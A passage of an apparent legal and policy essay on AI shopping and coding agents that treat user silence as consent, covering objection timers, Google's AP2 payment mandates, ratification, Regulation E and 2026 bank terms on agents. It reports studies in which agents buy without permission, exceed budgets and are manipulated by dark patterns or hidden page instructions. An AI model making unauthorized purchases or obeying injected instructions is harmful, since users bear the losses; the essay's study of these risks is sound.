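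The remaining possibility is to make the company that provides the assistant pay. Coyle warns in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that under current UK law the losses tend to fall on users and payment firms instead of the companies that design and deploy these systems. An assistant that picks the wrong subscription has usually performed its service badly, which entitles the user to remedies such as a price reduction. The user may also have a claim for misrepresentation if the company presented the assistant as neutral but designed it to favor more profitable choices. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must implement by December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses such as the price of an unwanted plan.

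A company can object that it doesn't know what its users want, and that some would blame the assistant for purchases they merely regret. It might also start asking users to approve everything, which would lead them to approve reflexively again. These are reasons to limit the company's liability to orders that its own records show were outside the instructions, but not to excuse it entirely. If 10 million people use an assistant and 1 percent of them each get one unwanted $15 charge, the total is $1.5 million. Each of those 100,000 people has little reason to sue over $15, but a company liable for the full amount would have a good reason to fix the fault.

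A court could hold the user to the seller's cat food plan and still let the user recover the cost from the company. UNCITRAL's model law doesn't prevent this, because it deals only with the parties to the contract and doesn't affect the user's claims against whoever supplied the system. The company may try to exclude such claims in its terms of service, so the user's chances would depend partly on whether a court enforced terms the user had probably never read.

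## Permission that an AI agent infers from no reply

A court that borrows the rules on authority works out after the event what the user permitted. An AI agent has to settle the same question before it buys, and it can treat four quite different things as a yes:

1. Approval of this transaction, as with ChatGPT Wallet. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that companies use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size.
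2. A standing permission. The payment processor Worldline gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to buy a particular pair of sneakers the moment they come out, as long as they cost less than €250.
3. An objection window that ran out, as with the cat food plan.
4. A guess from past behavior. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes an agent that books flights, a hotel and a car for a trip to the Dolomites, using preferences it has picked up from the user's emails, browsing and earlier bookings.

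The Dolomites trip is a hypothetical example, and the clearest objection windows are in tools that write software rather than in shopping assistants. Those tools are still useful to study because their makers have published how long the agent waits for a reply and what it does if none comes.

### Plans that go ahead on a timer

Devin, Cognition's AI coding agent, often proposes a plan before writing code. By default, it waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*. Users can change this in the settings or click "Wait for my approval" to stop the timer.

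Google's coding agent, Jules, also shows a plan with a button to approve it. If the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan on its own. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* mentions a timer but not its length, and says there is "no need to babysit." Google's *FAQ* invites users to submit a task and go do something else, so many of them will be away when the timer runs out.

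Devin's window meets Simmons's conditions for tacit consent fairly well when the developer is watching the screen. Thirty seconds is too short to read a detailed plan but long enough to click a button that asks for more time. A developer who has stepped away doesn't know about the question, so their silence isn't consent. With Jules, users who don't know the timer's length also can't tell when it will be too late to object.

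Letting a coding agent proceed when a timer runs out with no reply probably does little harm, because the developer asked for the task. The agent treats silence as approval only of how it does the task, and the developer can usually throw away bad code. If an agent used the same timer for a purchase that nobody requested, it would be treating silence as approval of the purchase itself.

Since January 2026, Google has used a second AI agent to review Jules's plans when no human approves them, before Jules writes any code. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5 percent reduction in the rate of failed tasks. The review improves the plans, but it can't supply the user's permission. Such a reviewer could find that a cat food subscription costs more than a competitor's, but it couldn't tell whether the user wanted a subscription.

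Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them, according to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's figures. If unanswered plans are no better, about two in five of the plans a timer approves would be ones the user would have rejected. That estimate may be too high, since people probably ask for plans on harder tasks and may reject a plan over a detail. Still, the figure does little to support the argument that silence usually means yes.

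By contrast, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 design guide, advises telling users clearly what will happen if they don't respond, and its default is for the agent to pause.

### Forty proposals a month

Suppose a shopping assistant makes 40 proposals a month. The user doesn't want 5 percent of them, and fails to see 20 percent of them before the objection window closes. Over a year, the assistant makes 480 proposals, of which 24 are unwanted. The user misses a fifth of those 24 and ends up with about five unwanted commitments, even after refusing every unwanted proposal they saw.

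The alternative is an assistant that needs a yes each time.

| In one year | The assistant needs a yes | The assistant needs only silence |
|---|---|---|
| Replies the user has to send | 365 | 19 |
| Wanted purchases delayed because the user missed the message | 91 | 0 |
| Unwanted commitments | 0 | 5 |

The objection window saves the user almost one reply a day, so a company could have good reasons to favor it. Its value depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a delay costs the user 50 cents' worth of annoyance and a reply costs 5 cents. Requiring a yes then costs about $64 a year. Relying on silence costs about $1 in replies plus the cost of the five mistakes, so it is better only if the average mistake costs less than about $13.

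A bag of cat food that the user can return might pass that test, but five subscriptions would not. If each is free for a month and then costs $15 a month, and the user never cancels, the five cost $825 in the first year. The case for an objection window is therefore much weaker for subscriptions than for small purchases that the user can reverse.

A longer window also reduces the number of unwanted commitments, to about one a year if the user misses only 5 percent of the messages.

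### Approval by habit

The example generously assumes that users refuse every unwanted proposal they see. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Hyrax reports a test in which people caught only 143 of 1,053 disguised dangerous commands (13.6 percent). They blocked about 17 percent early in a session but about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89 percent.

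People do better in some settings. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve each action let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that they saw in prompts, or 40 percent. If the user of the shopping assistant is equally lax, the assistant that needs a yes produces about 8 unwanted commitments a year instead of none, and the one that needs only silence produces about 12 instead of 5. Asking is still better, but by less than the table suggests. (Saying nothing takes less effort than clicking "approve," so the true figure for silence could be higher than 12.)

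Having users write their own rules in advance did not solve the problem. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. The rule writers approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions that their rules referred to them. Comparing that rate with the other group's is unreliable, because the rules had already changed which actions the rule writers saw.

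Prompts can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the approval was automatic, for example because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, such as a short command without the effects of the script it would run. A shopping prompt that read "Start free trial, $0 today" would similarly omit any later charge.

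Anthropic responded to the problem by making auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the model makes permission decisions for the user in this mode, and safeguards monitor actions before they run. This seems sensible for commands that delete files, because almost nobody wants those to run by accident. It would work badly for shopping, because whether a $15 cat food plan is a mistake depends on the user, and a general test for dangerous actions cannot determine that.

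### What the user signs under Google's payment protocol

A payment protocol is a set of technical rules that an agent, a seller and payment companies use to exchange information about a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records what the user permitted in digitally signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. The Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy these items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

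If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the seller signs the checkout. The user then sees the order on a "Trusted Surface," a screen that must run on ordinary code instead of an AI model, and approves that exact order.

If the user will be away, the user signs "open" mandates, which contain limits but no particular order. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives the sequence:

1. The user sets a shopping task, and the agent drafts open mandates with limits for it.
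2. The Trusted Surface shows the limits. The user proves who they are, for example with a fingerprint, and agrees. The Trusted Surface signs the mandates, and the user leaves.
3. The agent puts together a cart that it calculates will fit the task, and the seller signs the checkout.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for this order with its own digital key and attaches the open ones.
5. The company that holds the payment details checks the payment against the user's limits. The seller does the same for the cart.
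6. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The limits can name acceptable products and sellers. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds a price range, a total budget, a range of dates and a frequency, such as monthly for up to twelve payments. If a company can't interpret a limit, it must treat the order as violating that limit, and may ask the user to approve the order directly.

AP2 is stricter than an objection window in that no step treats a user's silence as a signature. With no reply by 6 p.m., the cat food assistant would have needed an open mandate that the user had signed earlier. But if the user had signed one for "pet supplies, any seller, up to $20 a month," the assistant could have joined the plan without sending a notice at all.

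AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the agent can finish the task, and one sample mandate for a pair of sneakers lasts an hour. A short expiry works for a single purchase, but an assistant that keeps a house supplied needs permission for months, and over that time the user may forget the limits or stop needing some of the supplies.

A price limit can also fail to stop an agent from accepting a subscription, because the limit applies only to the current payment and a free first month costs $0. A list of acceptable products would be a better safeguard if it distinguished a single bag of cat food from a cat food subscription.

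Users can also set the wrong limit. Dakota, a payments company with its own system of mandates, warns that confusing a total cap with a per-payee cap is the most common way to authorize more than intended. Someone who wants to spend $100 a month across three shops, but enters $100 as the limit for each, has authorized $300 a month.

### What the record cannot prove

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. Luitel points out that the shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may each hold accurate records, none of which connects the charge to the instruction.

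AP2 should stop this purchase at the checkout if the user has signed nothing and the shop insists on a mandate. It gives less protection if the agent misreads the user's instruction, because the agent drafts the limits that the user signs. If it drafts "one shirt, under $30" and the user approves that out of habit, the signed record will show a valid purchase, and the words "do not buy it" will exist only in the provider's chat history. AP2 does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants.

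The signature on a mandate may not be the user's. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows either the user's own digital credential to sign the mandate or the company that provides the agent to sign with its key after obtaining consent on its own screen. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but it proves only that the company vouched for the user's consent. If the user and the company later disagree about what the screen showed, the mandate reflects only the company's account.

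Under either arrangement, a fingerprint is good evidence that the user was there and weak evidence that they read the limits.

AP2 also doesn't specify how to resolve disputes or how long companies must keep the records. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival standard, asserts that a dispute under AP2 "has no evidence." This criticism uses the names of AP2's older mandates and is too strong for the current version. Together, the mandates and receipts show the limits, the order and the payment, which is a lot more evidence than most card disputes have. BIAN is right that they don't explain why the agent chose that order.

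### How well agents keep to their limits

Under AP2, ordinary code compares the order with the limits, so a payment above the ceiling should fail whatever the agent does. Without such a check, the user depends on the model to obey the limits. Researchers have tested in several ways whether models do so, and newer models are better at obeying a simple numerical limit.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate sales of cars, electronics and real estate. The buyer received the retail price and a budget between 80 percent of the seller's estimated cost and 120 percent of the retail price. At the lowest budgets, walking away was usually the right move.

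AI buyers exceeded their budgets at rates from 0.36 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76 percent for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The rate was 2.18 percent for GPT-4.1 and 2.73 percent for o3. No model exceeded its budget when the budget covered the full retail price. With a generous budget, however, some models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller how much they could spend.

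In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, on clothing purchases and hotel bookings. When an otherwise attractive item cost 20 percent more than the user's stated limit, the models went ahead 0.4 percent of the time. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because a fixed price is easier to refuse than a persistent seller.

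The models mostly ignored the price when it was below the limit. When their instructions left them some freedom, they went ahead with 91 to 99 percent of otherwise good purchases, whether the item cost an eighth of the limit or nearly all of it. They seem to have treated the limit as permission to spend any amount below it. AP2's documentation includes a similar example, a $199 payment under a $200 limit.

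Fifteen annotators, acting as the user, decided how far an AI agent could go in 270 cases. Even when the item suited the user, the price was normal and returns were allowed, they withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 judgments. When an annotator hadn't allowed an automatic purchase, the models still made one between 39 percent of the time (Gemini-2.5-Pro) and 87 percent of the time (Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B). GPT-5.5 did so 51 percent of the time.

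Those rates depend on the prompt, which described a user who didn't want unnecessary interruptions. Under the most cautious wording, the models almost never bought when evidence about the product was missing or contradictory. The annotators were also playing a role and often disagreed. Still, many people would tell a shopping assistant "don't bother me unless you have to," and few would mean "buy anything under the limit." Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74 percent said they would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

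A seller's page can also manipulate an agent into doing something its user doesn't want. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave agents 700 web tasks with dark patterns, 600 on generated sites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, the manipulation worked on people 31 percent of the time. It worked 60 percent of the time on an agent using o3, 68 percent on Claude Sonnet 4, 71 percent on GPT-5 and 79 percent on GPT-4o. With the dark patterns removed, no agent took the unwanted action.

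The researchers had made the generated patterns harder after an agent beat the first versions, so these rates don't describe everyday shopping. But results on real sites were similar, at 55 to 71 percent for agents and 33 percent for people. The gap between agents and people was smallest for "sneaking," which includes extras that a page selects in advance. People fell for it 55 percent of the time and agents 50 to 86 percent. If an agent overlooks a pre-ticked box, the order goes through with the extra, and the seller treats the unchanged box as consent even though the user never had a chance to untick it.

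These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist manipulation better. But Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and models that reasoned for longer were easier to manipulate, so more capable models aren't necessarily more resistant.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful result about persuasion in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions in the businesses' descriptions, while some attacks redirected all of GPT-4o's payments. It may be easier for an agent to resist a false claim in a description than to notice an option that a web page has already selected.

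The agents in this market were poor at comparing offers. Every model favored the first proposal it received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

During an objection window, the user sees only the agent's choice. A user who does not object may reasonably assume that the agent compared several sellers, when it may have taken the first one that answered.

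### Guessing what the user would allow

An agent that could predict its user's answer would have little need for an objection window. Shimizu and colleagues tested how far this is possible by training a separate simple statistical model for each person on 30 to 40 of that person's judgments. Each model then predicted whether the person would allow an automatic purchase in other cases. The median score was 0.79, with a range of 0.61 to 0.93 across people.

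That is better than any single prompt and model tested, but if the score holds for the assistant with forty proposals a month, the assistant would still misjudge about eight of them, sometimes buying when it should have asked and sometimes asking needlessly. The predictions also didn't carry over between clothes and hotels. For the one annotator who judged every case, accuracy in choosing among three answers fell from at least 83 percent within a category to about 32 percent across categories, which is no better than chance. Someone's record of buying cat food may therefore be a poor guide to whether they would let an agent book a vet.

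The annotators had also thought about each case, whereas a real assistant would learn mostly from past clicks. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. An assistant trained on those approvals would learn that its user says yes to nearly everything. It might then stop asking, and the user's silence would look like another approval in the record.

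## How silence after a commitment can bind the user

By the time the cat food user gets home, the plan is in place, the seller has a card number, and a $15 charge appears on the statement every month. If the user stays silent, the plan can become binding even though the assistant never had permission to join it, and the deadline for getting the money back can pass.

### Adopting a purchase by keeping quiet

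Lawyers call it "ratification" when a principal adopts an act that nobody had authorized at the time. Suppose the whiskey bar's manager placed the $800 order for mocktail supplies with a supplier who knew about the manager's $500 limit. Because the supplier knew, the order didn't bind the owner when it was placed. But if the owner then reads the invoice, says nothing and serves the drinks, the law treats the order as if the manager had had permission all along.

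Under section 4.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, a person ratifies an act by agreeing to it or by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of agreement. Silence can be enough if a person who didn't agree would normally have objected, which is close to the reasoning in *Hobbs*. Using the goods is usually better evidence of agreement than silence, because people who reject an order rarely use what was delivered.

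Ratification covers the whole transaction, so the owner can't keep the ginger beer and refuse the rest. This could be harsh for subscribers, because a user who knows the terms and keeps the free first bag may also have ratified the monthly charges.

Section 4.06 of the Restatement provides the main protection. Under it, a ratification doesn't bind people who didn't know the material facts and didn't realize they didn't know them. The Restatement distinguishes knowledge from notice, which a person can have just by receiving a proper notification, even an unopened one. Because ratification requires knowledge, an unread email from the assistant or an unread bank statement shouldn't be enough.

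A user who sees one $15 charge and assumes it was for a single bag doesn't know the most important fact, that the charge will recur. After four identical charges, it is much harder to believe that the user doesn't know this. A user who suspects that the assistant has signed up for something and decides not to look is in a worse position, because section 4.06 doesn't protect people who know they are missing the facts.

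It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. The law often treats a principal as knowing what an agent knows, but courts generally don't use an unauthorized agent's own knowledge to show ratification. If they did, almost every unauthorized act would count as ratified. Suppose, though, that a second assistant reads the user's bank statements and files them without comment. The seller could compare this assistant to a bookkeeper, whose knowledge normally counts against the employer. I find the comparison weak because the knowledge requirement is meant to ensure that the principal had a real choice, and this user did not.

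Even a seller that proves ratification may have violated ROSCA, which requires the user's consent before the charge. Ratification is retroactive in agency law, but it is hard to see how later approval could meet that requirement.

Courts have sometimes been less forgiving about unread statements. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an executive's assistant obtained credit cards without permission and ran up hundreds of thousands of dollars in charges. The executive didn't examine the monthly statements. A federal appeals court held that the early charges were unauthorized, but that once he had had a reasonable chance to check the first statements, his failure to do so gave the assistant apparent authority for later charges. A user whose AI assistant both shops and handles the bills could be in much the same position.

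### Sixty days to complain

Under payment law, the effect of a customer's silence depends more on deadlines than on what the customer knew. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. A customer who wants the bank to investigate an error must report it within 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it. The period runs whether or not the customer opens the statement, but the bank must allow more time for reasons such as a long hospital stay.

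Suppose a thief uses a stolen debit card number to pay for a $15 monthly plan, starting on January 15. The bank sends a statement on January 31, so the 60 days end on April 1. If the customer first complains on December 31, the customer can normally recover the three charges from January to March, or $45. The customer loses the other nine charges, or $135, if the bank can show that a report by April 1 would have prevented them. If the thief took $2,000 a month instead, the customer could lose $18,000, because no cap applies to these later transfers.

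The rules for credit cards come from a different statute and are kinder to people who don't read their mail.

| | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| Most the customer can lose on unauthorized payments | $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, then up to $500 | $50 |
| Effect of waiting more than 60 days after the statement | No limit on later losses that a timely report would have prevented | The $50 limit stays, but the customer loses the right to a formal billing dispute |
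| The money during a dispute | It has already left the account, though the bank may have to refund it provisionally | The customer can withhold the disputed amount |

A customer can also dispute a credit card charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This gives the user in the cat food example an argument that doesn't depend on who placed the order. It works only if the user writes to the card company in time and hasn't used the food.

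Subscriptions paid from a bank account have two further safeguards. The consumer must authorize recurring transfers in a signed or similarly authenticated writing, and can stop the next transfer by telling the bank at least three business days before it is due. It is unsettled whether an assistant's click can authenticate such a writing for its user. A signed permission like those AP2 uses would be better evidence than a click, if it covers recurring payments.

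### When the agent has the password

These limits mostly protect people against unauthorized transfers, and the definition of that term causes difficulty for anyone who lets an AI agent into a bank account:

1. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.
2. The definition excludes a transfer by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device." This means a card, code or other means of getting into the account, which can include a username and password.
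3. The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorized.
4. Until then, according to the regulation's official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority given. The commentary's examples are a family member and a co-worker.
5. So if an AI agent, or the company that runs it, counts as such a person, a user who shares a password is liable for the agent's mistakes until the user contacts the bank.

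The user gains little at step 5 by arguing that software isn't a person. The argument is correct, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization. But if the agent is only a tool, the consumer started the transfer, and a consumer's own transfer isn't unauthorized either. The user has a stronger case when somebody else has taken control of the agent.

| Who started the transfer | Likely result under Regulation E |
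|---|---|
| The user, with the agent as a tool | Authorized |
| The company that runs the agent, using a password from the user | Authorized until the user tells the bank that permission has ended |
| The same company, using a password that the user never gave the agent | Unauthorized, if the user got no benefit |
| A thief who stole the password from the agent | Probably unauthorized |
| The agent, after hidden text on a web page tricked it into paying the thief | Unclear |

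The last row is the hardest case. The thief supplied the instruction, but the agent made the transfer with a password the user gave it. A court could reasonably treat the thief as the person who started the transfer, or treat the agent like an unreliable relative who fell for a scam.

No regulator or court has decided whether an AI agent falls within the exclusion, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a report in the Swedish business newspaper Realtid. Lawyers expect the question to come up soon. Those interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* thought agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

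The exclusion is reasonable for relatives. A bank can't know that a son had permission to withdraw $40 and took $400, whereas his mother chose to trust him and can stop. This argument applies only partly to AI agents. The user chooses the agent but usually can't judge how it will behave when a web page contains hostile instructions.

### What the banks changed in autumn 2026

In October 2026 several large American banks found AI agents inside customers' accounts. Some had tried to make transactions, and some had phoned the bank, according to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*. The banks can't easily tell an agent from its user, since both log in with the same password. Executives feared that agents would spend or move money without explicit instructions.

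JPMorgan Chase changed the terms of its digital services on October 27. Colliander reports that the terms forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details, and that a customer who lets in an outside AI agent anyway accepts all the risks and losses. The *Terms of use* for the bank's website similarly make users responsible if an agent misinterprets their instructions, or if it "performs unintended actions or exceeds the authority you gave it." The agent must also identify itself as an AI agent and answer truthfully when the bank asks.

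Citi followed in mid-November. Once a customer has given an outside agent access, Citi treats everything the agent does as the customer's own act, according to the Korean news report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). The customer also bears the loss if hackers break into the agent or it leaks the password. The new terms don't cover Citi's own AI agents. PNC changed its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

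Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24 and apply to roughly 70 million digital customers. Under the new section 15, quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), an AI agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you," and the bank doesn't monitor or review what agents do. Customers use agents at their own risk, including the risk that someone manipulates the agent with hidden instructions. The definition of an agent is wide enough to include a simple bookkeeping script that runs on a schedule.

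The bank's contract already applied much of this to human helpers. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) let a customer appoint a "delegate" to use an account. It made the customer responsible for all of the delegate's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend," until the bank had been told otherwise and had time to act. Section 15 extends roughly the same rule to software, although customers appointed human delegates through the bank's own tools, which can limit what a delegate does.

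Wells Fargo customers are responsible for "properly and timely revoking any authorization" they have given an agent. They must now also keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. Colliander, citing the trade newspaper American Banker, reports the same duty and adds that Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to tie a customer's liability to such evidence. A spokesperson said that customers can give and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it.

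That is a good reason to require customers to tell the bank, but a weaker reason to require proof. Under Regulation E, a customer can end the exclusion by telling the bank, even by phone. Federal law also requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorized, and consumers can't waive their rights under the statute. So if a consumer phones on Monday to say that an agent no longer has permission, and the agent moves $500 on Wednesday, the bank probably can't refuse a refund just because the consumer has no screenshot.

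In the American Banker article, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked about a harder case, in which the customer did everything correctly and the agent carried on regardless. If the customer told the bank, the loss should fall on the bank under Regulation E. If the customer only switched off the agent in its own settings, assuming that was enough, the customer could lose money by not having told the bank.

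The bank terms apply only as far as the law allows, and both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan say so in their agreements. Press coverage has tended to pass over this. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026), for instance, has a headline saying that customers are on their own. That may well be right for an ordinary overreach, such as an agent paying the wrong bill, but Regulation E probably put the loss on the customer even before the banks changed their terms. Citi's rule on hacking is more doubtful, because the customer didn't give the hacker access, and a contract can't turn the hacker's transfers into authorized ones. The new terms probably matter most to small businesses, because Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts.

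The banks' worry about security is reasonable, and a bank that had to refund every purchase a customer regretted would be insuring software it didn't build or choose. The banks also have commercial reasons for concern. Colliander points out that agents looking for the best interest rate could move savings out of low-paying accounts, which would make deposits more expensive for banks. The banks are also building their own assistants.

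California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (December 8, 2026). The state has not announced any finding. The banks were probably already aware of the issue, since their trade association had held a symposium on it a year earlier, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments*.

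### Whether continued use is consent

Most Wells Fargo customers never actively agreed to section 15. The bank told them in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), "You don't need to take any action," and explained that the new agreement would apply if they kept using its online services after November 24. It had used nearly the same wording a year earlier in *We’re Updating Our Zelle® Transfer Service Addendum* (2025), a notice about its money transfer service. People who regularly receive such messages learn that nothing happens when they ignore them.

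The notice is also milder than the contract. It tells customers that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as their own, while under section 15 the bank does. It mentions "your responsibilities for managing the tool's access to your accounts" but not the duty to keep evidence, so a customer who read only the notice would have had no reason to keep any.

California's Court of Appeal considered a similar notice in *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998). A leaflet that the bank put in with customers' monthly bills in 1992 announced that disputes would go to arbitration or to a private referee instead of a jury. The bank relied on a clause in the original contracts that let it change their terms, and on the fact that customers had kept their accounts open. The court ruled against the bank because the power to change terms covered only the kinds of matters that the original contracts dealt with,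 and those did not include how to resolve disputes. Customers who received the leaflet and did nothing had not agreed to give up a jury.

*Badie* would help a Wells Fargo customer with some parts of section 15 more than others. The bank can fairly argue that the contract already made customers responsible for a helper's transactions, so extending this to software is a change on an existing subject. The duty to keep evidence looks more like an addition. But the customer would first have to get a court to apply *Badie*, and the May agreement chose South Dakota law and sent most disputes to binding arbitration, with no class actions. A customer who has lost $200 will rarely find this worth the trouble. That makes California's inquiry more important, because a state regulator doesn't need to go through arbitration.

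In April 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down a clause in Postbank's consumer contracts that let the bank propose a change two months in advance and treat the customer's silence as agreement. The court found the clause too broad because it let the bank change almost any part of the contract, including the price, without the customer saying yes. The ruling seems to leave some room for treating silence as agreement to narrow changes.

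Banks then argued that customers had accepted the changes anyway by using their accounts. The court rejected this in November 2024. A savings bank had introduced a fee of €3.50 a month and €6 a year for a card, and had deducted the fees from 2018 to 2021 from a customer who never agreed to them but kept using the account. The court ordered the bank to repay all €192, even though the customer had paid for more than three years without complaining. People need an account to take part in ordinary life, so using one doesn't show that they accept new terms.

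The German reasoning seems right about what use of an account can show. A Wells Fargo customer who paid the electricity bill on November 25 did what the same customer had done on November 23, and it is hard to see the later payment as a new agreement. The best argument for the American approach is that the contracts are different. Wells Fargo can end its online service at any time, so it can also offer to continue it on new terms. A customer who knows this and keeps using the service takes the benefit on those terms. American courts often accept this argument when the notice was clear.

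The weak point is again the word "knows." Like the owner of the collapsing porch, the customer also needs a reasonable chance to refuse, and the only way to refuse here was to stop banking online. That is a heavy burden to put on someone whose wages and rent go through the account, just to avoid a term about software they may not use.

Requiring a yes from everybody would also have drawbacks. If it took each of 70 million customers ten seconds, it would take about 194,000 hours in total, and many would click without reading. After 2021 German banks had to ask millions of customers for their agreement, and some threatened to close the accounts of people who didn't reply, which for many customers was probably worse than the new terms.

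AI agents may make continued use an even weaker sign of consent. Under the March 2026 version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), customers accept its terms when they use the service or let "any other person(s) or entity(ies)" use it for them. Wells Fargo's May agreement had a similar rule for persons the customer authorizes. Suppose a Wells Fargo customer never opened the notice, and their AI assistant logged in on the morning of November 25 to check the balance. If the bank treats that login as the customer's own, the login counts as the customer's agreement to take responsibility for the assistant's mistakes.

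## Ways to regulate commitments that AI agents start

A bank that counts a login as agreement to its new terms decides what the customer's silence means and benefits from it. Subscription sellers are in the same position, and lawmakers wrote the rules on negative options with them in mind. Whether similar rules suit AI agents depends largely on who sets the deadline for answering an agent's notice and who earns money if nobody answers.

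### Who profits from the silence

The comparison is closest when the agent belongs to the seller. Suppose the cat food company's own assistant writes to someone who once bought a bag, "I'll start your monthly plan at 6 p.m. unless you object." The company sets the deadline and keeps the $15. Unlike a book club member, who agreed to join and has ten days to respond, this customer never signed up and has only hours. In the UK, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published by the main consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), states that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it. The maximum fine for breaking consumer law is 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

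A provider that runs a shopper's assistant and takes a fee on each sale has a similar motive. The assistant in the earlier example made 480 proposals a year, 24 of them unwanted, and its user missed a fifth of the notices. Suppose the provider earns $1 per order and shortens the objection window so that the user misses half of them. Unwanted orders rise from an average of 4.8 to 12 a year, which brings in $7.20 more per user, or $72 million from 10 million users. Wanted orders go through whether or not the user replies, so all the extra orders are ones the user would have refused.

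Users who notice can leave, which restrains the provider. If they pay $20 a month, each departure costs the provider $240 a year, and the shorter window becomes unprofitable once it drives away 3 percent of them. But the card study suggests that many people won't notice a $15 charge for months.

The comparison is much weaker where the user is the provider's only source of income. That provider gains nothing from an unwanted bag of cat food, so its errors are more like those of a careless employee than those of a discount club. (It may still hope that users forget about the $20.)

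An agent can also help people avoid charges from negative options. The CMA's research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant that flags unused subscriptions and cancels them with the user's approval. In the earlier example of a free trial, 700 unwilling customers paid the seller $48,900 in a year. If half of them had an assistant that cancelled before the first charge, the seller would receive about $24,500 less. According to the paper, such help is likely to matter most to people with little time or confidence. Rules that made assistants too tiresome to use would prevent some unwanted purchases, but other people would keep paying for subscriptions they don't want.

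Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* (2026) traces the lack of such help to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened unions, which help workers, and stockbrokers, who help investors, but passed consumer legislation that dealt only with the buyer and the seller. Today, Van Loo argues, established businesses can often shut out a third party that tries to help the buyer. For example, Block Party, an app that let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or reposted an abusive tweet, closed after Twitter ended its free access.

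### Amazon's attempt to keep an agent out

Amazon tried to use an anti-hacking law to block a shopping agent. The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional part of Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. It can shop on Amazon through the user's account. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. The dispute centered on the short text a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in that text, so Amazon had trouble blocking it.

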